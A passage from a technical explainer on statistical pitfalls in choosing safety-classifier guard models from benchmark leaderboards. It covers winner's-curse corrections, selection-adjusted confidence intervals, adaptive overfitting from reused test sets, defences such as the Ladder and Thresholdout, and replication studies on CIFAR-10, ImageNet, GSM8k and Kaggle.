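This correction is probably too small, because the recalls don't follow a normal distribution. Eight guards caught between 67.9% and 85.6% of the health items, while the other six caught between 5.6% and 57.4%. These six make V very large, which reduces the shrinkage. The top eight have a mean recall of 75.1% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives a correction of 0.55 points and a recall of about 85.1%.

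The second figure is more plausible and falls within the 0.2 to 0.9 points estimated earlier from the gaps between the guards. But it depends on a cut-off chosen after looking at the scores. Harsh and colleagues also report inconsistent health recall for GuardReasoner, one of the eight, with 72.3% in one table and 79.9% in another. Using the higher figure changes either correction by less than 0.1 points.

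Shrinkage probably did poorly in the simulation by Xu and colleagues for the same reason. They fitted one distribution to all 173 models, most of which scored well below the top. The method subtracted only 0.32 points from the winner's score on average, when the true excess was 1.41.

### Intervals that allow for selection

Analysts can account for selection by adjusting the confidence interval instead of the score. The usual 95% interval for MD-Judge's health recall runs from 82.8% to 88.4%, but it is valid only for a guard chosen in advance.

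*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops confidence intervals that take the win into account. MD-Judge could have won only by scoring above Qwen Guard's 82.2%, so a conditional interval treats its score as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below 82.2% cut off. The interval contains the true recalls for which a score of 85.6% would not be surprising under that distribution. If the guards' errors are independent, it runs from 82.4% to 88.4%. This is almost the same as the usual interval, because MD-Judge's lead is more than twice the standard error of its score.

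Conditional intervals become extremely wide when the lead is small. If Qwen Guard had caught only one item fewer than MD-Judge, the lower limit would have been about 40%. A guard that cleared the cut-off by luck, with a true recall well below it, would probably do so narrowly, so the method cannot rule out very low recalls after a narrow win. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that these intervals have infinite expected length.

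Andrews and colleagues' hybrid interval limits how long the conditional method's intervals can get. It starts with wider intervals that are likely to contain the true scores of all the guards at once, then applies the conditional method only to values inside the winner's interval. When there is a clear winner, the hybrid interval is slightly wider than the usual one, because the first step uses part of the permitted 5% error. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid method also covers the true score 95% of the time only on average over all possible winners, while the conditional method does so for each guard that might win.

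Both methods require normal errors and a known or estimated correlation between the guards' scores, so they need item-level results. In experiments with only roughly normal errors, *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found that conditional intervals were short but contained the true value less often than they should. When recall is close to 100% on a small category, as with the self-harm scores, the errors are far from normal.

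Zrnic and Fithian's own method works with any pattern of correlation. The simplest method that does so is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 14 guards. Each interval then extends 2.91 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96. All 14 intervals are correct at once at least 95% of the time, so the winner's interval is correct at least that often, whichever guard wins. For MD-Judge's health recall, the corrected interval runs from 81.4% to 89.8%.

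A Bonferroni correction allows for 14 possible winners even if most have no realistic chance. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction allocates almost none of the permitted error to guards that are far behind. If two of 14 equally noisy guards are level and the other 12 are very far behind, its interval extends only 2.24 standard errors either side of the winner's score. With a single clear winner, the interval shrinks to the usual one. In other cases, it extends further below the winner's score than above it, because luck tends to make that score too high.

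The method needs only the scores and a bound that each score's error is unlikely to exceed, so a developer can apply it to a published table. In the health category, the version for guards with unequal standard errors effectively ignores the six weakest guards when setting the lower limit. This raises the limit only from 81.4% to about 81.7%, because the other eight guards still count as possible winners. Zrnic and Fithian say that the hybrid method is typically the most powerful when item-level results are available and the errors are close to normal, though theirs is often competitive.

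The zoom correction also gives a list of candidates that could truly be the best. Zrnic and Fithian calculated such lists at 90% confidence from models' average win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The list had six models with the zoom correction and nine with the Bonferroni correction.

Few guard benchmarks publish even the usual intervals. *BELLS-O* (2026) does, and its test of output moderation has 100 harmful items per category. In the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, one version of Qwen's guard caught all 100 items, with an interval from 96% to 100%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 99.4% on average over repeated runs, with an interval from 95% to 100%. The intervals overlap so much that the 0.6-point difference is little evidence that Qwen's guard is better. Both intervals also assume that the guard was chosen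 in advance, so a guard picked for winning the category would need a wider one.

### A range for the winner's rank

Some developers care more about whether the winner is really the best guard than about its exact score. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm (2024) developed confidence sets for ranks and applied them to neighbourhoods and to countries' school results. To build a confidence set for a guard's rank, a developer compares it with every other guard, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the many comparisons. The guard's best possible rank is one plus the number of guards that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of guards minus the number that are significantly worse.

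In the health category, MD-Judge is compared with 13 other guards, so a Bonferroni correction requires a lead of 2.89 standard errors. If the errors are independent, MD-Judge leads Qwen Guard by 1.6 standard errors and third-placed WildGuard by 3.5, with the remaining guards further behind. The 95% confidence set for its rank is therefore first or second. A developer could reasonably narrow the choice to these two guards and decide between them on false positives or cost.

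Xu and colleagues report ranges of ranks that look similar, but their ranges describe how ranks vary across the bootstrap resamples. They state that these ranges do not provide simultaneous confidence coverage.

### What the corrections leave out

These methods correct only the luck in S − B, for a fixed pool of guards, and cannot detect contamination. If a guard's training data included 50 of the 591 health items, the guard would probably catch them in both halves of any split and in every bootstrap resample, so its score would look equally good throughout. Adaptive overfitting causes the same problem if a vendor has tuned its guard on the items the developer later splits.

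The leaderboard can also understate how many candidates were tried. A vendor might test 20 versions of a guard on a public benchmark and publish only the best, so a correction based on the leaderboard would count one candidate instead of 20. Xu and colleagues name selective reporting, adaptive submissions and contamination as possible sources of further bias. They also say that the relevance of their results to deployment depends on how representative the benchmark is. Distribution shift is part of B − D, and resampling the benchmark's items cannot measure it.

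Sample splitting can fail to remove the winner's curse when scores come from a model's predictions instead of observed results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in research on decision rules, such as rules for choosing which city to send each refugee to. The data show whether a refugee found work in one city, but not what would have happened in the others. Researchers therefore train a model to predict employment in every city, and send each refugee to the city with the best prediction. To avoid the winner's curse, some then estimate the benefit with a second model, trained on a separate half of the data.

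The split makes the random errors of the two models independent, but not their systematic errors. If both models are misspecified, meaning too simple to represent how employment works, both may predict too much employment for the same refugees in the same cities. The rule sends refugees to those cities, and the second model repeats the overestimate, so the false benefit appears real. More data would not correct this error. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false benefit is arbitrarily large, even though the predictions are accurate on the original data, that data comes from random assignment, and the evaluation uses sample splitting. They show that regularisation, a standard technique for preventing overfitting, can have the same effect even when the type of model is flexible enough to represent how employment works.

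They also simulated a refugee programme in which no rule could do better than random assignment. Evaluating rules with predictions still showed employment gains of about 60%, similar to the gains of 22% to 75% in published studies of real programmes. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported benefits from such rules, 53 had evaluated them with predictions.

Bastani and colleagues exempt the simpler case of choosing from a finite set of options by their average observed results. A guard leaderboard normally fits this case, since every guard runs on every item and each guard's recall is a plain average. The exemption would not cover a developer who trained a model to predict which guard will be right about each prompt, then reported the predicted accuracy without running the guards.

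Automated labels can cause a similar problem. If a guard tends to make the same mistakes as the tool that scored the RealToxicityPrompts passages, its measured recall will be too high on both halves of any split.

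## How repeated use of one test set can mislead

The usual corrections for luck assume that every guard was finished before its maker saw any results on the test set. But a vendor might score a guard on WildGuardTest, adjust its threshold or training data, score it again and keep the better version. This adaptive overfitting can inflate scores more than ordinary luck would, even if the vendor acts in good faith and never trains on the test items. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice. It cites a model that was deliberately tuned this way and reached the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards, which compare predictions of how drugs behave in the body.

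### Models fixed in advance

Suppose that k models exist before anyone collects the n test items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that one model's measured accuracy is more than ε away from its true accuracy to 2 exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large. Setting that total to δ and solving for ε gives

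ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

WildGuardTest has 1,699 items. For 100 models, the formula gives 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that every measured accuracy is within 4.9 points of its true value. The bound is 3.3 points for a single model and 6.2 points for 10,000. It grows like √(log k / n), so testing many more fixed models increases it only slightly. The formula covers accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly, but not F1.

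### Models chosen after seeing results

The formula fails if a developer chooses the second model after seeing the first one's score, because the second model then depends on the test items. Dwork and others formalized this problem in 2014. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain how to get a weaker guarantee by counting every model the developer might have chosen.

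Accuracy on n items can take only n + 1 values, from 0 correct to n correct. A developer with a fixed way of responding to results could therefore move from the first model to at most n + 1 different second models, and from each of those to at most n + 1 third models. These possibilities form a tree of roughly (n + 1)ᵏ models. Because the tree covers every possible result, it does not depend on the actual test items, so the formula for fixed models applies to the whole tree. The error is at most of the order of √(k log n / n).

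For 1,699 items and 100 models, this calculation gives a bound of about 47 points, which is too large to be useful. The worst case is usually summarised as √(k/n), which is 24 points here. This formula leaves out constants, so it gives only the rough scale of the possible error.

The tree argument also shows that some adaptive tuning is fairly safe. If a developer can only set a guard's threshold to one of 100 preset values, every search ends at one of 100 guards fixed in advance. The bound is still 4.9 points, however often the developer looks at the results. The danger grows with the number of different guards the developer could end up choosing based on the results.

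### How random guesses can top a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt use a simple attack on a leaderboard for two-class labels to show that the worst case can happen. The attacker sees the scores but never the labels.

1. Submit k lists of random labels, marking each item safe or unsafe by the toss of a coin.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Label each item by a majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

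Every random list has a true accuracy of 50%. On 1,699 items, the kept lists score about 51% on average, by luck. With 100 submissions, the attacker keeps about 50 lists. Each kept list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on each of these items, so a majority vote of 50 such lists has an expected score of 55.4%. On new items, the majority vote's expected accuracy is still 50%.

The table compares this attack with choosing the best random list. The last two columns are normal approximations for 1,699 items, and all gaps are in percentage points.

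| Submissions | 95% bound for models fixed in advance | Average excess of the best random list | Average excess of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 1,600 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 20.8 |

Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the excess from the majority vote, as √(k/n) predicts, but hardly changes the excess of the best single list. Rounding the scores doesn't help much, because Blum and Hardt's proof still holds if the leaderboard rounds to steps of 1/√n, or 2.4 points here.

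An attacker can also start from a good guard. Suppose a guard reliably labels 1,449 of the items correctly and is no better than a coin toss on the other 250. Randomly changing those 250 labels across 100 submissions, then taking the same vote, would add about two points to its score without improving the guard. A vendor does something similar when it trains many versions of a guard, keeps those that score well on the test set and combines them in an ensemble, though its versions are not random guesses.

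### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to use a holdout many times. The developer can examine a training set freely, but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The organiser sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for how many times the algorithm may reveal a holdout score. Thresholdout then handles each model as follows.

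1. Calculate the model's score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Check whether the two scores differ by more than the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, report the training score.
4. If they do, report the holdout score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the training and holdout scores are close, the developer learns only that the training score is about right. When they are far apart, the noise hides the effect of any single holdout item. Dwork and colleagues prove that this makes the process differentially private, meaning that changing one item hardly changes the probability of any output, so the developer learns too little about individual items to tailor a model to them.

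One experiment tested Thresholdout, a method for reusing a holdout set, on random data. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on that holdout, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and the scores it reported were off by at most about 4 percentage points, which was the threshold set for the method. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were informative about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

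In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the model rarely overfits the training set. But for 100 queries, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires a holdout of about 5.5 million items. Dwork and colleagues used much less cautious settings in their experiments and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later proved better bounds and extended the approach to many more kinds of statistics.

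A guard that has almost memorised its training data would use up the budget quickly, because its training score would nearly always be far above its holdout score. The theorem holds for any other dataset in place of the training set, so an organiser could publish a separate set of labelled prompts to use instead.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reveals even less. A leaderboard needs an accurate score for the best model so far, but not for every submission. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one point, and the leaderboard then works as follows.

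1. Score the new model on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the best announced score by more than the step size, announce its score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

Suppose a leaderboard announces accuracy in one-point steps and the best announced score is 85%. A guard that scores 85.6% leaves that figure unchanged, but one that scores 86.3% raises it to 86%. The leaderboard can therefore announce only about 100 improvements, however many models people submit. This makes the set of models that people could submit in response to the announced scores much smaller.

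The Ladder also blocks most of the random-guessing attack. Among 1,600 random lists, about 800 score at least 50%, but only about eight set a new record, even without a minimum step. The attacker therefore has only about eight useful lists to combine.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items, even if developers choose each model after seeing all the earlier results. The constants again make the guarantee weak on a small test set. With 1,699 items, the bound is about 27 points for 100 submissions and 32 points for 10,000. The Ladder did much better than its bound in an actual attack on 4,000 labels, where its error was no larger than luck among random lists would produce. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

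Another version of the Ladder needs no preset step size. It reports a new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two models on the same items. If two guards disagree on 200 of 1,699 items, the new guard needs a net gain of more than 14 items, or 0.8 points. Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic, because its usual justification assumes that the new model does not depend on the test items.

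Both defences require an organiser who keeps the labels hidden and controls every score. Few guard benchmarks have one. Developers can obtain the labels for XSTest and WildGuardTest, so a vendor can privately score as many versions of its model as it likes, and no public leaderboard can limit what the vendor learns from those scores.

### Why ordinary development may do less harm

Most developers don't submit random guesses, and their normal working habits make the worst case less likely. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. Hardt and Recht connect this with publication habits, since researchers tend to publish a model only if it clearly beats earlier ones.

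A second reason is that models tend to make similar errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting images into 1,000 classes. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. As with the winner's curse, shared errors reduce how much luck can affect the differences between models' scores.

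Mania and colleagues turned this into a bound on how many models a test set can support. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the standard method allows about 257,000 fixed models if every score must be within one point of its true value. Allowing for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. It can also reduce the size of the tree when developers choose models adaptively. Twenty designs selected at random from an automated search for neural networks on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, agreed in this sense on an average of 97.5% of images.

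Mania and colleagues left open whether models are as similar in other kinds of classification. Different guards also agree more often than they would by chance, and successive versions of one guard are probably even more alike. But guard benchmarks are much smaller than ImageNet, so their scores are less precise. On 1,699 items, the measured accuracy of even a single guard has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points if its true accuracy is 85%.

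*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), on AI agents that do machine-learning research, discusses a related way to estimate overfitting, based on how much information someone would need to reconstruct a model if they knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set. A short description has little room for details of particular test items. Describing a change to one threshold takes only a few bits, while describing a long list of special rules, each added because it raised the test score, could take thousands.

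Reusing a test set can inflate scores more when there are fewer classes, which puts guards at a disadvantage. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) studies an attacker who knows nothing about the labels of a test with n items and m classes. As long as the number of submissions, k, is small compared with n/m, the attacker can inflate a score by at most about √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of submissions needed for a given inflation therefore grows at least in proportion to m. With 1,000 classes, for example, a random guess is almost always wrong, so its score reveals little about any item's label.

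The same researchers found that prior knowledge weakens this protection. They started with an ImageNet model that usually ranked the right answer in its top two, so an attacker could treat each image as a choice between two classes instead of 1,000. Even so, their best attack inflated the score by only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions to a test set of 50,000 images.

Safe/unsafe labels have only two classes, so guards get the least of this protection. Dividing the unsafe items into eight harm categories doesn't help if the benchmark only scores whether the guard flagged each item. A test that also required the correct category would offer somewhat more protection.

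### Why many categories weaken the Ladder

The Ladder works because only a new record reveals anything, and new records are rare. A benchmark with separate scores for each harm category has many possible records. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study benchmarks with d criteria, where users can choose any weights that add up to one and ask for the best score so far under those weights. A guard leaderboard that reports recall for each category allows this, because a developer can weight the categories to match an expected mix of traffic.

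Their example has three models and two criteria, and lower scores are better. In the table, the models are hypothetical guards, and the criteria are the percentages of items they miss in two harm categories.

| Guard | Self-harm missed | Threats missed | Equal weights | Threats only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Suppose developers submit the guards in the order A, B, C. On a leaderboard with equal weights, B improves on A by 10 points, and C does not change the top score. If users can also ask for the best guard on threats alone, C beats B by 30 points, and the leaderboard must also announce C's score. When users can choose from more weightings, more submissions can rank first on at least one of them, and each announced score gives later developers more information about the test set.

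Allouah and Duchi measure this with what they call frontier capacity. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. If users can choose any weights, frontier capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

They then work out how many test items a leaderboard needs to keep its best scores accurate to within a fixed error. For a fixed number of criteria, the required number of items grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required number of items grows like √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. The √k rate applies when the organiser uses the best available protection. If the organiser publishes every score, the worst-case error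 is √(k/n), where n is the number of test items, so n has to grow in proportion to k.

The jump can require only a few criteria, because log k grows slowly. When k is 3,000, its natural logarithm is about eight, which is the number of categories in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. But the theorem doesn't give a usable value for the constant, so it can't show whether eight categories are enough for the full effect.

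The proof shows how an attacker could use such a leaderboard to answer almost any question about the test set. The attacker prepares a sequence of models, each of which will be best by a clear margin under its own weighting, then makes a small change to each one. The effect of that change on the score depends on the answer to a question about the test items. The margin ensures that the model still comes first, so its score must be published, and the attacker can work out the answer from it. The √k result holds even if the leaderboard shows only the winner, because the attacker can submit pairs of models and narrow down each answer by seeing which one wins.

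Picking a separate winner in each category is a milder case. If users can ask about only one category at a time, the frontier capacity is 1 + d × ⌊1/γ⌋, where d is the number of categories, γ is the margin and the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 5 points, the capacity is 21 for one category and 161 for eight, so eight categories allow about eight times as many announcements. The required test set grows like √k only when the number of categories is on the order of k.

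This milder result applies only if the leaderboard shows nothing beyond the best score in each category. A published table of every guard's recall in every category lets anyone compare guards under any weighting. If vendors then improve their guards in response to those comparisons, the harsher result applies.

Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, the Frontier Ladder. It accepts a new model's scores only if they improve on the accepted scores by a margin under at least one permitted weighting, and it adds noise to both the decision and the scores. It considers every permitted weighting because a model that doesn't help one user may be the best choice for another. If the leaderboard checked only the weighting requested by a user asking about self-harm, it would discard a guard that is useless for self-harm but perfect for threats, and could not offer it to a later user asking about threats.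 The number of items the Frontier Ladder needs can still grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested how easily multi-criteria feedback can produce a false winner on four existing language model benchmarks. They split each benchmark's items into a small set for planning the attack, a reused set that supplied the leaderboard scores, and a held-out set that they used only at the end.

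The attack resembles Blum and Hardt's, but starts from two good models instead of random labels. The attacker uses the planning items to pick two models that tend to make different errors. Each submission is a router, a rule that sends each prompt to one of the two models at random. After thousands of submissions, the attacker keeps the routers that looked good in the feedback and combines them by majority vote into a final router. Only this final submission depends on earlier results.

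They compared two kinds of feedback, both more restrictive than publishing every score. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's average score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it showed a router's scores on all the criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. They ran 250 trials per benchmark, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out items.

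| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any trial. The researchers also measured the largest gap between the best announced score on the reused items and the best score on the held-out items. In the worst tenth of trials, this gap was at least 8.4 points with Pareto feedback and 4.1 points with scalar feedback, averaged over the four benchmarks.

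Pareto feedback did more damage because it revealed the scores of far more routers. On HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard announced the scores of about 1,018 random routers per trial with Pareto feedback and about two with scalar feedback. On HELM Lite, it announced almost none with scalar feedback, which explains the very low rate of false winners. Even so, the average of 48.5% shows that announcing only new records does not fully protect a leaderboard that has no minimum step.

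Requiring a larger improvement reduced the rate of false winners. On HELM Capabilities, the rate fell to 66.8% with Pareto feedback when a submission had to beat all earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting. With scalar feedback, it fell to 8.4% when the same margin applied to the average score. With very large margins, however, the leaderboard failed to announce genuine improvements.

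A developer who chooses a guard for each harm category is also building a router. With 14 guards and eight categories, there are 14⁸, or about 1.5 billion, possible routers. If all the guards were fixed in advance, the formula for fixed models would give a bound of 8.5 points on 1,699 items, compared with 4.9 points for 100 models. The routers in the attack were much more flexible because they could choose a guard separately for every prompt, which gave them far more ways to fit the test set.

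The attack shows that these benchmarks are vulnerable, but it does not show that normal development exploits the weakness. Allouah and Duchi chose the pairs of models deliberately and made thousands of submissions solely to extract information. They leave open how often ordinary developers come close to this, and suggest that similarity between models may partly explain why reusing test sets has often done little harm in practice. Determining whether normal development exploits the weakness would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models, then checking whether the gains persist on fresh items from the same source.

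## What fresh test sets and competitions show about leaderboard overfitting

In theory, repeated use of a test set can inflate scores by tens of points. Several groups have measured the actual inflation by comparing scores on a heavily used test set with scores on items not used to develop the models. They studied image classifiers, language models and other predictors, but no guard models. Each study design leaves different possible causes of a score gap mixed together.

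| Design | What researchers compare | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh replication | Scores on an old test set and on a newly collected copy | Whether a drop comes from adaptive overfitting, contamination or small differences between the two sets |
| Public and private scores | Scores on two parts of a competition's test data | Whether a leader's fall comes from luck or adaptive overfitting |
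| Deliberate tuning | Models chosen on the test set and models chosen on separate data | How much tuning ordinary developers do |

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been developing models against CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images for almost ten years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new images to find out whether the scores had become inflated. They drew the new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and matched the original mix of keywords. They also followed the original labelling instructions and removed near-duplicates of existing images. They ran no classifiers on the new images until the set was complete.

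All 30 models scored lower on the new images. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 85% for widely used designs and from 97.1% to 93.0% for the best model. In 2019, Recht and colleagues repeated the test with more models and added 10,000 new images for ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The margin of error on a test set of that size is about one point, so chance can't explain the drop.

Adaptive overfitting should leave a recognisable pattern. Later models are the product of more tuning, so some of their gains on the old test set would be false, and each extra point there would bring less than a point on the new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. With accuracy in percent, their fitted lines were

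new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet.

A slightly harder test set can produce this pattern without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). This is the same as saying that it succeeds when its skill exceeds the difficulty plus a standard normal error. The difficulty and the error together have mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the classifier's accuracy is

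Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing their order, and the strongest classifiers lose the fewest points. On CIFAR-10, an increase in μ that lowers a classifier from 93% to 85% would lower one at 97.1% to 92.7% and one at 85.6% to 73.3%. The actual classifiers with those scores fell to 93.0% and 73.1%. The model fits these figures closely, but Recht and colleagues warn against treating it as the true explanation.

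They also tested the effect of difficulty directly. For ImageNet, they had asked crowd workers to pick out the images that belonged to each class, and used the answers to build three versions of the new test set.

| How the researchers chose the images | Workers who picked each image, on average | Change in models' average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the pick rates of the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
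| At random from images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most frequently picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

All three versions contain correctly labelled images from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That is about as large as the range in accuracy across nearly all the neural networks in the study. Recht and colleagues conclude that differences between the old and new images, the counterpart of B − D, probably caused most of the drop. They could not exclude a form of adaptive overfitting that produces about the same drop for every model. Detecting it would require a second random sample from the original data, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

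The rankings held up well overall, but less well among the leaders. On ImageNet, the top model scored 82.9% on the old test set and the fourth scored 82.5%. Both scored 72.2% on the new one, where they ranked third and first. In the 2018 study, the five best CIFAR-10 models were within 0.2 points of each other on the old images and up to 1.6 points apart on the new ones, though some of that spread is sampling error. These results support choosing a model near the top over one far below it, but they are weak evidence of which of the top few is best.

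### A new version of a maths benchmark

Contamination is a bigger concern for language models because they learn from internet text, which may include benchmark questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a replica of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems. The replica, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems written by people without help from language models.

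Zhang and colleagues did more than most to show that GSM8k and GSM1k were equally hard. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets. A large drop on GSM1k is therefore unlikely to come from harder problems.

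The largest drops were about eight points. On 1,205 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of one or two points but not one of eight. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of mid-2024 did about equally well on both sets. Even the models with large drops could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

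The study also included several lesser-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used GSM8k. Many of them did substantially worse on GSM1k. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who picks models by leaderboard rank, because their GSM8k scores had helped these models rank that high.

To check for contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions a relatively low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their training data included a few GSM8k examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k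 scores, or collected training data that resembled the benchmark. The replication can't separate the effects of these practices from the effect of memorising the questions.

The strongest models' good results may not extend to harder benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that changed the numbers in problems from MATH, a more advanced set, to create new versions. Its results suggested substantial contamination even in leading models.

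### Public and private scores in competitions

Machine-learning competitions provide a comparison without requiring a new test set. On Kaggle, the largest competition site, participants see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout the competition, but scores on a private part decide the final ranking. If the organisers split the data at random, both parts come from the same population, so B − D plays no role.

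*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. The competitions covered many kinds of data and model, so the study is much broader than the two image replications. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The few clear exceptions among competitions scored by accuracy had very small public test sets, or test items that were not independent, such as many recordings of the same few people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also reports that public and private scores generally rise together during a competition, although both can vary considerably.

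Individual teams can still overfit badly. In a 2014 competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, which attracted nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. A plot of its results shows a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. When researchers resampled the data, the winner's lead held up, but the order of second and third place was uncertain.

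A fall in rank is weaker evidence of overfitting when the private set is small. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for systems that rank documents for search queries. The top system on 5,793 public queries had an average rank of third or fourth on 45 private ones, depending on the measure. Adaptive overfitting could explain this, but so could noise, since noise can only lower the rank of a system already in first place. Xu and colleagues found that luck alone inflates the top scores on many language-model benchmarks.

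Kaggle participants also have good reason to avoid overfitting, since they know a private score will decide the result. A guard vendor that reports a score on a public benchmark usually faces no such check.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Replications and competitions don't show how much tuning took place. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert controlled the amount of tuning by doing it themselves. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, using eight model designs per dataset and repeating the procedure 30 times for each design.

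1. Divide the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with the last two the same size.
2. Train 30 versions of the model with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate.
3. Pick the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first version's test score from the second's.

The validation and test sets are interchangeable, so the two ways of picking yield equally good models on average. The average difference in step 4 therefore estimates S − B for a model picked on the test set. In the table, the inflation is an average over the eight designs, and the standard error is for a single score at the dataset's average accuracy. The last two columns show how many of the eight designs overtook a rival because of tuning on the test set.

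| Dataset | Classes | Test items | Inflation (points) | Inflation (standard errors) | Overtook a rival, one design tuning | Overtook a rival, all designs tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (digits) | 10 | 736 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE (entailment) | 2 | 509 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |
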